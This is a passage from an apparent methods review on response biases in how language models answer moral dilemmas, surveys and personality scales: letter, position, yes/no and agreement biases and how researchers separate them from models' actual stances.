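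They measured selection bias as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the answer letters. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on the MMLU exam, it was 5.5 percentage points. They then shuffled the letters (the list might run B, D, A, C) so that a preference for a letter could not come from its position. The bias barely changed, at 5.1 points. When they removed the letters and asked for the text of the option, it fell to 1.0.

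Zheng and colleagues conclude that label bias is the main cause and that position bias is irregular. Without option letters, Llama 30B and Falcon 40B still had a marked position bias, and two Llama 2 models became slightly more biased on some exams. Simple instructions helped little. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly left the figure at 6.1, and asking it to think step by step brought the figure to 4.5.

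The test without letters also changed how the models' answers were measured. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out a whole option, and for the other models Zheng and colleagues compared length-corrected probabilities of the option texts. Some of the improvement may have come from this change rather than from removing the letters.

Averaging over every order removes both biases if they are balanced, but the number of orders grows quickly. Two options have 2 orders, four have 24 and six have 720. Zheng and colleagues instead rotate the options so that each one appears once under each letter, which takes only as many prompts as there are options. They found that the average tended to spread probability more evenly than the original answers did. When their correction changed an answer, the model had usually had low confidence in the original answer. This fits Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour on the Moral Machine,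 where order mattered most for the features that seemed to influence its choices least.

### Census questions and nearly random answers

Averaging over option orders can also leave very little of a model's apparent preference. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) used the first-token readout to record 43 models' answers to 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover subjects such as sex, health insurance and income.

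With the answers in random order, all the models chose A too often, and many of the smaller ones chose it almost every time. The researchers then assigned letters and positions independently for five families of open models. Bias toward a letter was more widespread than bias toward a position, and it persisted in larger models while position bias faded.

They suspected that small models favour "A" because it often begins English sentences. To test this, they replaced the label "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, and the small models switched to "I". They then used letters with more similar frequencies, such as "R", "S" and "N". Label bias became somewhat less common, but position bias grew substantially, so the order of the options still needs to be balanced when the labels are neutral.

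When averaged over the possible orders of the options, the base models' answers were almost evenly spread on every question. In the census, the spread of people's answers depends on the question. The sexes are close to evenly split, but most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4 was the most similar to real people, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

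Here too, models that behave differently can have similar averages. A small model that always picks A will show an exactly even split once its answers are averaged over both option orders. Larger base models often spread their answers widely before any averaging. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' adjusted figures for the two kinds of model are nearly the same.

An even spread is also a sensible answer to some of these questions. If a prompt asks for "this person's" sex without describing anyone, the model has nothing to base an answer on. A scenario about whether to run over a pedestrian does give it a basis, and most models in MoralChoice answered such scenarios as people would. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got very similar results on several thousand questions from opinion and values surveys, so the pattern is not limited to census forms.

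Evenly spread answers are most similar to those of whichever group disagrees most among itself, which affects claims about whom a model resembles. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, among other groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these two groups had the most evenly spread answers within the categories of politics and income, so a model that picked answers at random would also have been closest to them.

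### Current practice

Later work has not made the problem go away. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three sets of factual questions and three sets of political and value questions. For each question they calculated the share of prompt versions that produced the most common answer:

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Political and value questions |
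|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |

This does not necessarily contradict Zheng and colleagues, who blamed labels more than position, because label bias also changes which option a model picks when the options move and the letters stay in place. A model that always answered A would score 0.25 on a four-option question asked in all four rotations, not far below 0.328.

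The score of 0.485 for factual questions is suspiciously low. The most common answer must be at least as common as the correct one, so the score cannot be lower than the models' accuracy across the orders. Either the models got fewer than half the questions right after reordering, or the analysis sometimes compared letters without checking which options they stood for. Kamal and colleagues do not give the exact models or their sizes, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

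Removing the labels now looks more promising than it did in 2023. In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, in base and instruction-tuned versions, on 1,235 opinion questions with six orders and four label formats. Instruction tuning cut the variation in responses by about half. When the order was random, the instruction-tuned models were more consistent without labels than with them. Zheng and colleagues had advised against removing letters, partly because it usually lowered exam scores, but that concern doesn't apply to moral questionnaires. The new result concerns opinion items on a rating scale, so it only indirectly supports using MoralChoice's "Repeat" wording in place of "A/B".

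The marginal action likelihood is still in use. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 of the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios. They used the same three wordings and two orders and collected ten replies to each combination, or 60 per scenario. They sorted the replies with rules and used a second model for apparent refusals and unclear cases. For 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of the rule-breaking action was below 0.5. Most companies' newer models were more decisive than their older ones, often with a median below 0.25, whereas most of the 2023 models had stayed near 0.5 on these dilemmas.

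Such low averages are good evidence of a preference about the actions themselves. A model that answered only by letter, position or the word "yes" would score 0.5 on every scenario, because each of these biases would favor each action equally often. Sauter and Schirmer also call the measure invariant to wording and order. This is true of the score, which no longer depends on which form a researcher chose, but the model's answers may still differ widely between forms.

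They mainly wanted to know how the score changes when the situation does, for example when the hostages in a dilemma become "your family". Most such changes made the rule-breaking action 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. They presented the original and altered scenarios in the same six forms, so a constant bias toward one letter cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A very strong bias can still hide a change, however. A model that answered only by letter would show no shift, the same result as a model that took the family into account and still followed the rule.

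## Yes or no: separating a moral judgment from the answer word

"Yes" and "no" are answer labels, like the option letters in a multiple-choice question, and a model may favour one of them regardless of the question. To detect this answer-word bias, researchers reword a question such as "Do you approve?" so that "yes" and "no" trade meanings, then check whether the model's decision stays the same.

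In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did this with realistic dilemmas. Their first study compared 285 people from a representative US sample with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. It used 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and 9 collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group. A second study, with 474 people, tested several logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. A third, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

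Most of the models tended to answer "no" to the moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse what they recommended. The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* reports that GPT-4o was the exception. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people did not share this tendency, although the wording affected their answers somewhat.

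The final study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the bias. The version trained as a chatbot leaned towards "no", but the pretrained version and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments, did not. This suggests that chatbot training causes the bias, at least in this model family.

### The word "no" or a preference for doing nothing

In most dilemmas, "no" is also a decision not to act, so a model that answers "no" could be biased toward either the word or inaction. In an example from 404 Media, the question is whether someone should leave a meeting to help another person. Asking instead whether they should stay rather than help can separate the two biases. A model biased toward inaction should now answer "yes". If the model answers "no" both times, it has recommended staying and then leaving, which suggests a bias toward the word.

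Cheung and colleagues found that the models leaned towards "no" and also had a stronger omission bias than people did. Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by an action.

Other designs cannot separate the two biases. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, rewrote 218 of MoralChoice's ambiguous scenarios as pairs. In one version of a scenario, a friend is waiting for an instruction to put down a badly injured deer, and the model is asked whether to give it. In the other, the friend will put the deer down unless someone steps in, and the model is asked whether to stop the friend. Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias, because those answers leave the deer alive in one version and dead in the other. The rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B.

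But "no" means doing nothing in both versions, so a model that favoured the word would get the same score as one that favoured inaction. A third question, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would distinguish the two biases, because a model would have to answer "yes" to choose inaction. Larger models in the same family had lower rates (11% for Llama 3.1 70B, 49% for the 8B version), which could reflect a change in either bias.

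### Evidence for "no" and evidence for "yes"

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, expected language models to show acquiescence, the human tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Braun gave five models nine classification tasks based on legal texts and phrased each question in five ways. A neutral version asked whether a clause was "Valid" or "Void". The others asked for a "yes" or "no" answer to questions such as "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

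In English, the plain yes/no question produced 31% to 203% more rejections than the neutral one, depending on the model, which is the opposite of acquiescence. Braun also reports more "no" answers to the "disagree" question in four of the five models, and concludes that the models tend to answer "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

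However, Braun uses the wrong baseline for the "disagree" comparison. A model that considers a clause valid should answer "no" when asked whether it disagrees that the clause is valid. The number of "no" answers should therefore match the number of times the model chose "Valid" or its equivalent in the neutral version, but Braun compares it with the number of times the model chose the other option. GPT-4o chose "Valid" or its equivalent 2,129 times in the neutral version but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,476 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than their neutral answers implied.

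A simpler check is to count the "yes" answers. A consistent respondent answers "yes" to exactly one of the "agree" and "disagree" questions about each clause, so half of all the answers to the two questions should be "yes". In Braun's English counts, the share is 49% for GPT-4o and 60% to 65% for the four open-weight models, which therefore leaned towards "yes" on this pair of questions.

Braun's rise in rejections after the neutral version remains, but answer-word bias may not explain all of it. The neutral version always named the accepting option first, so some models may have picked that option because it came first.

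Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, also found that many models became more likely to answer "Yes" when the question invited agreement. Replacing a word with its antonym, which should reverse the answer, was especially likely to make the models inconsistent. Some of these tendencies were present before chatbot training, which suggests that chatbot training is not the only source of such biases. This doesn't directly contradict the Llama result, because a response to agreement-seeking phrases is different from a general lean towards "no".

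The exact phrasing of a question can greatly change how often models agree. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as which pet to get or which job offer to take, and tested both options of every choice. "A dog is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than "A dog is the better choice, right?" in 103 models, by 27 percentage points on average. Compared with a neutral question, "right?" tended to raise agreement in older models and lower it in newer ones.

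Parikh then had the models answer with the letters A and B in place of "yes" and "no". The rise in the older models mostly disappeared, falling from 24 points to 6 for Phi-4 and from 16 to 0 for Qwen 2.5 72B, so much of their apparent agreement had been a tendency to answer "yes". The newer models' resistance to "right?" persisted in 48 of 49 cases, so it was a response to the question and not to the answer word.

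### What a "yes" contains

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used the same method on moral dilemmas and separated more of the possible causes. The experiment ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Of the 20 dilemmas, 19 have the same story text as in Cheung and colleagues' materials. Each dilemma sets an action favoured by weighing costs and benefits against one that follows a moral rule.

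The basic prompt contains the story, a "Do you APPROVE" question about the cost-benefit action, and an instruction to answer only with yes or no. A "yes" may mean that the model approves of the action, but it could also result from a bias towards affirmative answers, the word "yes" itself or the option printed first.

Huang's first step is to replace "approve" with "oppose" and leave everything else unchanged. Let p+ be the probability that the answer favours the action when "yes" favours it, and p− the probability that it favours the action when "no" does. Two numbers then summarise the pair:

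z = p+ + p− − 1

b = p+ − p−

The first, z, is the model's stance, from −1 (always against the action) to +1 (always for it). The second, b, is the bias, which is positive towards "yes" and negative towards "no". A model that favours the action 90% of the time under both verbs has z = 0.8 and b = 0. One that answers "no" to everything has p+ = 0 and p− = 1, so z = 0 and b = −1. Its stance looks neutral, but b shows that this results from a bias towards "no". An average over A/B order can likewise look neutral for a model that always picks A.

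Changing the verb does not show whether the pull comes from the word or from its place in the prompt. Huang therefore also prints the options as "no or yes". If b has one value with "yes" first and another with "no" first, then

word part = (b with "yes" first + b with "no" first) ÷ 2

position part = (b with "yes" first − b with "no" first) ÷ 2

The two parts add up to the apparent bias, which is the value of b in the usual order. A negative position part means the model is biased towards the option printed last.

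Because the word "yes" always gives the affirmative answer, a preference for the word can't be told apart from a preference for the affirmative verdict. To separate them, Huang uses neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Eight versions cover every combination of the two verbs, the two letter assignments and the two print orders. Verdict attachment is the share of replies that mean "yes" minus the share that mean "no", averaged over all eight versions. A model that answers only by content scores 0, because a "yes" to one verb requires a "no" to the other. A model that always picks A or always picks the first option also scores 0.

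### A visible bias and a hidden one

The table shows some of the results. Small differences between rows mean little, because each figure is based on at most 18 dilemmas. Some models refused the two dilemmas about veterinary care, so Huang left those two dilemmas out of the main comparisons. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Configuration | Apparent bias | Word part | Position part | Verdict attachment (A/B labels) |
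|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5, no thinking | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no thinking | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
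| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, high reasoning | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.01 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking answered "no" almost every time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. Most of its bias of −0.91 came from the word (−0.70) and the rest from position (−0.21), so printing "no" first would have reduced the bias only to about −0.48. Many of the model's replies did not follow the format, and only 43% of the planned sets of four matching answers were complete, so the direction of the bias is more certain than its size.

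Answering "no" to both questions is not strictly a contradiction, since a person with no view might neither approve nor oppose. But that person would also choose the letter for "no" under both verbs, which would make verdict attachment strongly negative. Sonnet 4.5's was +0.04, though over only 11 dilemmas. GPT-5.4-mini's results are further evidence that having no view doesn't explain Sonnet 4.5's answers. Huang counts 17 of the 18 dilemmas as near GPT-5.4-mini's tipping point, where its yes/no answers could easily go either way, and all 18 as near Sonnet 4.5's. Yet GPT-5.4-mini had almost no bias towards either word.

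GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Its apparent bias was −0.08, so a researcher who only reversed the verb would have considered it nearly unbiased. With neutral labels, however, its verdict attachment was +0.42, meaning 71% of its replies were affirmative. Together with its stance of −0.28 in the same test, this implies that it answered affirmatively in about 57% of replies when asked whether it approved of the action and in about 85% when asked whether it opposed the action. Its verdict attachment was similar with "1" and "2" as labels (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39).

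Huang describes this as a component that the ordinary test hides. If the yes/no version does hide an affirmative pull, a pull of similar size towards the word "no" must be cancelling it. Luna's other results do not fit that explanation well. The model had almost no preference between the Chinese words for yes and no (+0.02), and it leaned towards "I do" over "I do not" (+0.29). The habit of affirming may instead arise mainly when the model has to translate its answer into a code. In that case, the +0.42 is evidence of a bias in coded answers more than in answers to plain yes/no questions.

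The figure also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang repeated the test using pairs of full questions about complementary actions, in the style of Cheung and colleagues, instead of changing a single verb. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, while its word part went from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias hardly changed (−0.91 to −0.96), and Haiku 4.5's grew from −0.74 to −0.94. Most of Luna's affirmative pull therefore depends on the words "approve" and "oppose", but the two Claude models' lean towards "no" does not.

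### Why the bias shows on undecided dilemmas

Nearly all of a model's bias can come from a few dilemmas. Huang describes this with a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability:

p = σ((θ ± m) ÷ s), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's stance on a dilemma, from −1 to +1, which Huang estimates separately from ratings. The size of the pull is m, which is added when the pull favours the action and subtracted when it opposes it. The parameter s sets how sharply the model's answers follow its stance, and a smaller s makes the answers more decisive.

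Take m = 0.4 and s = 0.3. On a dilemma where the model is undecided (θ = 0), the two probabilities are σ(1.33) = 0.79 and σ(−1.33) = 0.21, a gap of 0.58. Where it fully supports the action (θ = 1), they are σ(4.67) = 0.99 and σ(2) = 0.88, a gap of 0.11. The pull is equally strong in both cases, but in the second it has little room to change the answer. The gap also depends on how decisive the model is:

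| Stance θ | Gap when s = 0.3 | Gap when s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.11 | less than 0.01 |

With the same pull, the wording almost entirely determines the more decisive model's answer when the model leans neither way, and has almost no effect when it leans strongly one way. Oh and Demberg found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. Changing the order of the outcomes affected its choices between humans and pets far less than its choices between men and women.

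A low average bias can therefore mean that a model has little pull toward "yes" or "no", or that the questionnaire was full of easy items, which would make almost any model look unbiased. GPT-5.4-mini's low bias is informative because a pull could have shown on almost all the dilemmas, and the fitted pull was still only −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. Gemini 3 Flash was near its tipping point on only three dilemmas, so a bias had little chance to appear on most of the test.

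Under the model, m and s should carry over to new dilemmas. To test this, Huang fitted them for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking, collected its ratings of ten new dilemmas, and recorded the predicted biases before decoding any of the yes/no answers. The word part of the bias averaged −0.49 against a predicted −0.44, and the position part averaged −0.32 against −0.37. But the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, so errors in opposite directions partly cancelled in the averages. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate than using the fitted curve. The curve is therefore a poor way to correct answers to individual dilemmas, though it explains well why bias is concentrated in close calls.

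### What reasoning changed

Letting a model reason before answering usually reduced a large bias towards "no". With a thinking budget of 8,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 and Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42. At maximum reasoning, Claude Opus 5's shrank from −0.32 to −0.04.

Reasoning did not help every model. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no apparent bias without reasoning, but a bias of +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. GPT-5.6-Luna's apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three settings, while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 without reasoning to +0.32 at low effort and +0.22 at high effort. Someone who looked only at the yes/no answers would have concluded that reasoning made no difference to Luna.

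A model asked to reason may not do so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls, and with a budget of 8,000 tokens it typically used seven. It reasoned substantially only at the maximum setting, where it used a median of 656 tokens. At that setting, the position part shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but the word part stayed about the same.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because Huang collected the maximum-effort answers about two weeks after the others and the service had been changing. Between June and August 2026, a measure of Sonnet 4.6's order effect roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09, although the model name stayed the same. The model's bias towards "no" was −0.273 both times. A comparison of reasoning settings needs data from the same days, because otherwise changes in the service may cause part of the difference.

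### Ratings and free text as a check

The stance θ is measured with questions that avoid the words yes and no. Huang asked each model to rate how acceptable the action was, how right it was, or how much one should do it, and then asked the same about the alternative. The 24 versions of these questions also varied the length of the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100) and which end came first. θ is the average difference between the ratings of the action and the alternative, rescaled to run from −1 to +1.

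These ratings also changed with the wording, but less. The standard deviation of θ across versions was typically 0.10 to 0.21, after removing random variation between repeats. This is small compared with the range across dilemmas, which was at least 1.35 of the scale's 2 units for every configuration. Most of the variation between versions came from the questions themselves. In the median configuration, only about 10% came from chance differences between repeats, so asking one version many times would not have removed the variation.

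For the other check, Huang had two models from different companies record which course of action the model chose in each free-text reply. The check covered 23,035 replies from 21 of the 23 configurations. Both coders found a clear choice in 97.5% of them, and they agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored. In all 159 disagreements, one coder found a clear choice and the other did not.

The high rate of commitment partly reflects the instructions. One of the twelve prompts begins "You must decide" and asks for a single course of action, so the format still required a choice, though it left the wording open. It was also harder to judge whether a reply had made a choice than the overall agreement suggests. When Huang coded 120 difficult replies without seeing the models' labels, agreement on whether a reply had committed was 88% with one coder and 78% with the other. When Huang and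 a coder both found a choice, they almost always found the same one.

For each configuration, Huang then compared the stance in the free text with the ratings, dilemma by dilemma. The median correlation was 0.87, the same as between the free text and z, the stance calculated from the paired yes/no answers. So even if a model has a strong answer-word bias, its view may be recoverable if the researcher asks the question both ways.

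A correlation measures whether two methods rank the dilemmas similarly, not whether they give the same answer on each. If one method made every action look somewhat more acceptable, the correlation could still be perfect. High correlations are also easier to reach with dilemmas as varied as these, which include some where nearly all the models rejected the action. Methods that agree on this set might disagree more on 20 dilemmas that were all close calls. The stories are also familiar and may have been in the models' training data, which could make the answers more consistent than they would be on new dilemmas.

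Agreement between methods also does not show that the judgment is good. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, where the cost-benefit option requires a sacrifice, Gemini 3 Flash rated that option +0.99, almost the highest possible rating, while the other models averaged about −0.67. Huang checked the raw replies and found that Gemini had not misread the scale. It argued for the sacrifice in its explanations and chose the same option in free text. The methods had measured a real difference between the models, but Huang notes that such consistency does not establish moral competence, either in Gemini or in the models that disagreed with it.

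## Agreement scales: separating a trait from a pull to one end

On a rating scale, the equivalent of a bias toward "yes" is a pull toward the high or low end, whatever the item is about. The best-known human version is acquiescence, and Braun cites an estimate of its size, around 10%. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 language models and concluded that such a pull accounts for most of the apparent differences between them in personality and attitude to risk. They did not test a moral scale, but the two main moral foundations questionnaires lack the kind of item needed to detect such a pull.

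### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

Personality questionnaires usually mix forward-keyed items, where agreement counts towards the trait, with reverse-keyed items, where agreement counts against it. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A worrier should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while a respondent with a pull towards high ratings will tend to agree with both.

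Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as a sum:

answer = midpoint + key × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The midpoint is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trait is the respondent's true position on that scale, and the key is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias is the same for every item, positive for a pull toward high ratings and negative for a pull toward low ones. The noise varies from item to item and mostly averages out, which leaves

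forward mean = trait + bias

reverse mean = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

The bias enters both means with the same sign and the trait enters them with opposite signs, so a little algebra separates the two:

trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) ÷ 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) ÷ 2 − midpoint

Suppose a model's answers to a neuroticism questionnaire, where 3 is neutral, average 4.2 on forward-keyed items about worrying and 3.6 on reverse-keyed items about keeping its cool. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.6) ÷ 2 = 3.3, close to neutral, and its bias toward agreement is (4.2 + 3.6) ÷ 2 − 3 = 0.9. With only forward-keyed items, its trait estimate would have been 4.2, making the model appear very neurotic.

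To score a mixed questionnaire, researchers first flip the reverse-keyed answers, so that a 4 becomes a 2, and then average everything. It follows from the equations that

score = trait + (1 − 2 × share of reverse-keyed items) × bias

The same model can therefore get very different scores:

| Share of reverse-keyed items | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 |
| A quarter | 3.75 |
| Half | 3.3 |
| All | 2.4 |

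### Opposite correlations in people and models

The correlation between the two means across respondents also shows whether respondents differ mainly in the trait or in bias. It is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high forward mean will have a low reverse mean, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, because both means will rise and fall together. Ignoring noise, the share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + correlation) ÷ 2.

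Meyer and colleagues used a 300-item personality inventory in which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They gave the models every item in a fresh conversation and compared the results with an archive of human answers. Five models gave the same number to every item, so the last column leaves them out:

| Trait | 20,993 people | 56 models | 51 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
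| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Excluding the five models that always gave the same answer, the share for models was still roughly 78% to 87%.

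Trouble with negation doesn't seem to explain the correlations. Many reverse-keyed items contain a "not", but the correlations hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues kept only the reverse-keyed items without one. Some models also leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end. They take this as evidence against a general habit of agreeing, which would have pushed all the models in one direction. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a similar split in yes/no answers, where some models leaned strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no".

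### What capability changes

Among the 46 open-weight models (1 to 70 billion parameters), larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlation between size and bias strength ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 and was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, which included Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini models, had about half the average bias of the open-weight models across 14 personality and risk instruments (0.23 against 0.48).

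Some of that gap could come from how the answers were collected. Meyer and colleagues used restricted decoding for the open-weight models but extracted the proprietary models' answers from ordinary replies.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models remain outside the human range, but whether they do depends on the comparison. The proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. These models were consistently more biased than the "average human", but that result is weaker than it seems because averaging thousands of people removes noise, as the researchers intended, but also cancels the real biases of people who lean in opposite directions.

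### High reliability without a trait

Researchers often defend a questionnaire score by showing that its items agree with one another. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items, n, and the average correlation between them, r:

alpha = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A bias toward one end of the scale raises r when all items are forward-keyed, because a model that favors high ratings will rate every item high. Meyer and colleagues tested this on 29 instruments, including questionnaires and gambling tasks. For the gambles, labeling the risky option "A" in some problems and "B" in others serves as reverse keying. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' average r was 0.61, and alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, r was about zero. The correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and r was −0.95 for models and −0.41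 for people.

The pattern also appeared when they read the open-weight models' answers from token probabilities, when they showed the earlier items in the same conversation, and when they reversed the answer scale for every item. Changing the readout is therefore unlikely to remove the problem. They suggest reversing the scale for only half of the items, which might separate the trait from the bias without new wording, but nobody has tested this.

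### The moral foundations questionnaires

Neither the original *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* nor the MFQ-2 has reverse-keyed items. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MFQ-2, and its scoring key takes a plain average of six items for each foundation. The items deliberately cover both virtues and vices, but agreeing with either kind raises the score. The proportionality items, for example, include both "It makes me happy when people are recognized on their merits" and "I feel good when I see cheaters get caught and punished."

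Atari and colleagues replaced the agree–disagree scale with ratings of how well a statement describes the respondent, because survey researchers had warned them about problems with the old format. The change may reduce a pull toward the word "agree", but it would not stop a respondent from favouring high numbers.

The difficulty affects human answers too. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, analysed MFQ answers from 11,496 people. Their best-fitting model included a factor common to all the items, which they call "general/acquiescence". Without reverse-keyed items, it is hard to tell a person who cares a lot about morality in general from one who tends to choose high numbers.

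What follows is an inference from the response model, not a finding about moral scales. If every item is forward-keyed, each foundation score equals the trait plus the full bias. Here is what an invented bias of 0.9 would do to a respondent with the views of the average moderate American, on the 0 to 5 scale:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 3.37 | 3.42 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.10 |
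| Bias of 0.9 | 4.27 | 4.32 | 3.57 | 3.65 | 3.00 |

The bias toward high answers raises every foundation's score by the same amount, so the differences between foundations don't change. This would hold even if the bias were stronger in the relevance part than in the agreement part, because each foundation has three items from each part.

The differences between foundation scores are reliable only while no score is too close to the end of the scale to shift with the others. On a scale that ends at 5, a care score of 4.8 can rise by at most 0.2, so if the pull raised purity from 2.1 to 3.0, the gap between them would shrink from 2.7 to 2.0 or less. In Huang's yes/no experiments, the pull had the most effect on close calls. If the same is true of rating scales, the pull will also distort the differences by shifting scores most on the foundations where a model has no strong leaning.

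Comparisons with human groups are more vulnerable to this bias. Abdulhai and colleagues added up the differences across the five foundations, so a bias of 0.9 on each would put our respondent 4.5 away from the group whose views it shares, which is further than DaVinci2 was from liberals (4.03). Even a bias of 0.3 would give a distance of 1.5, about the same as between DaVinci2 and moderates.

Some published results are hard to explain by a uniform pull to one end of the scale. The models in Kirgis's study were stricter than Americans about care but more lenient about loyalty, whereas a uniform pull would have moved both ratings in the same direction. Aksoy's results for GPT-3.5 Turbo are more ambiguous. The model scored higher on loyalty and authority in Russian than in Spanish, which could mean that it favours both foundations more in Russian or that it gives higher ratings in that language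 whatever the question.

### Checking the MFQ for bias

Reverse-keyed items would be easy to write for the agreement part. For example, the authority items could include "Children should learn to question authority." The relevance part is harder, because a person who thinks suffering is relevant to right and wrong will also think the absence of suffering is relevant.

The two attention checks offer a rough substitute. A pull toward high ratings should raise the score on the item about being good at math, and a pull toward low ratings should lower the score on the item about doing good rather than bad. But both items have obvious answers, so a model could pass these checks and still have a bias that affects less obvious items.

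Researchers more often reverse the answer scale. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) did this with 17 models on the MFQ and on tests of sexism and racism. On all three tests, most models changed many of their answers. In the worst case, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. When the prompt ended in "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:", most models kept at least 75% of their answers, so random variation between runs can explain only part of the changes seen when the scale was reversed.

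Jung and colleagues reordered the answer options but kept each number attached to its label, so "5: strongly agree" was printed first. This test detects whether a model favors a position in the list. A model that always chose 5, or always agreed, would still have looked consistent, but reverse-keyed items would reveal that tendency.

### When all the models share a trait

Bias can account for most of the differences between models even if each model's answers reflect the content of the items. Suppose all models are agreeable, with trait scores close to 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while their biases have a standard deviation of 0.3. The variances are 0.01 and 0.09, so bias accounts for 90% of the variation between models. Yet a model with no bias would average 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones, so its answers would clearly depend on what the items say.

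The reliability results have the same weakness. Correlations between items depend on differences between respondents, so they will be low on a balanced scale if the models barely differ in the trait.

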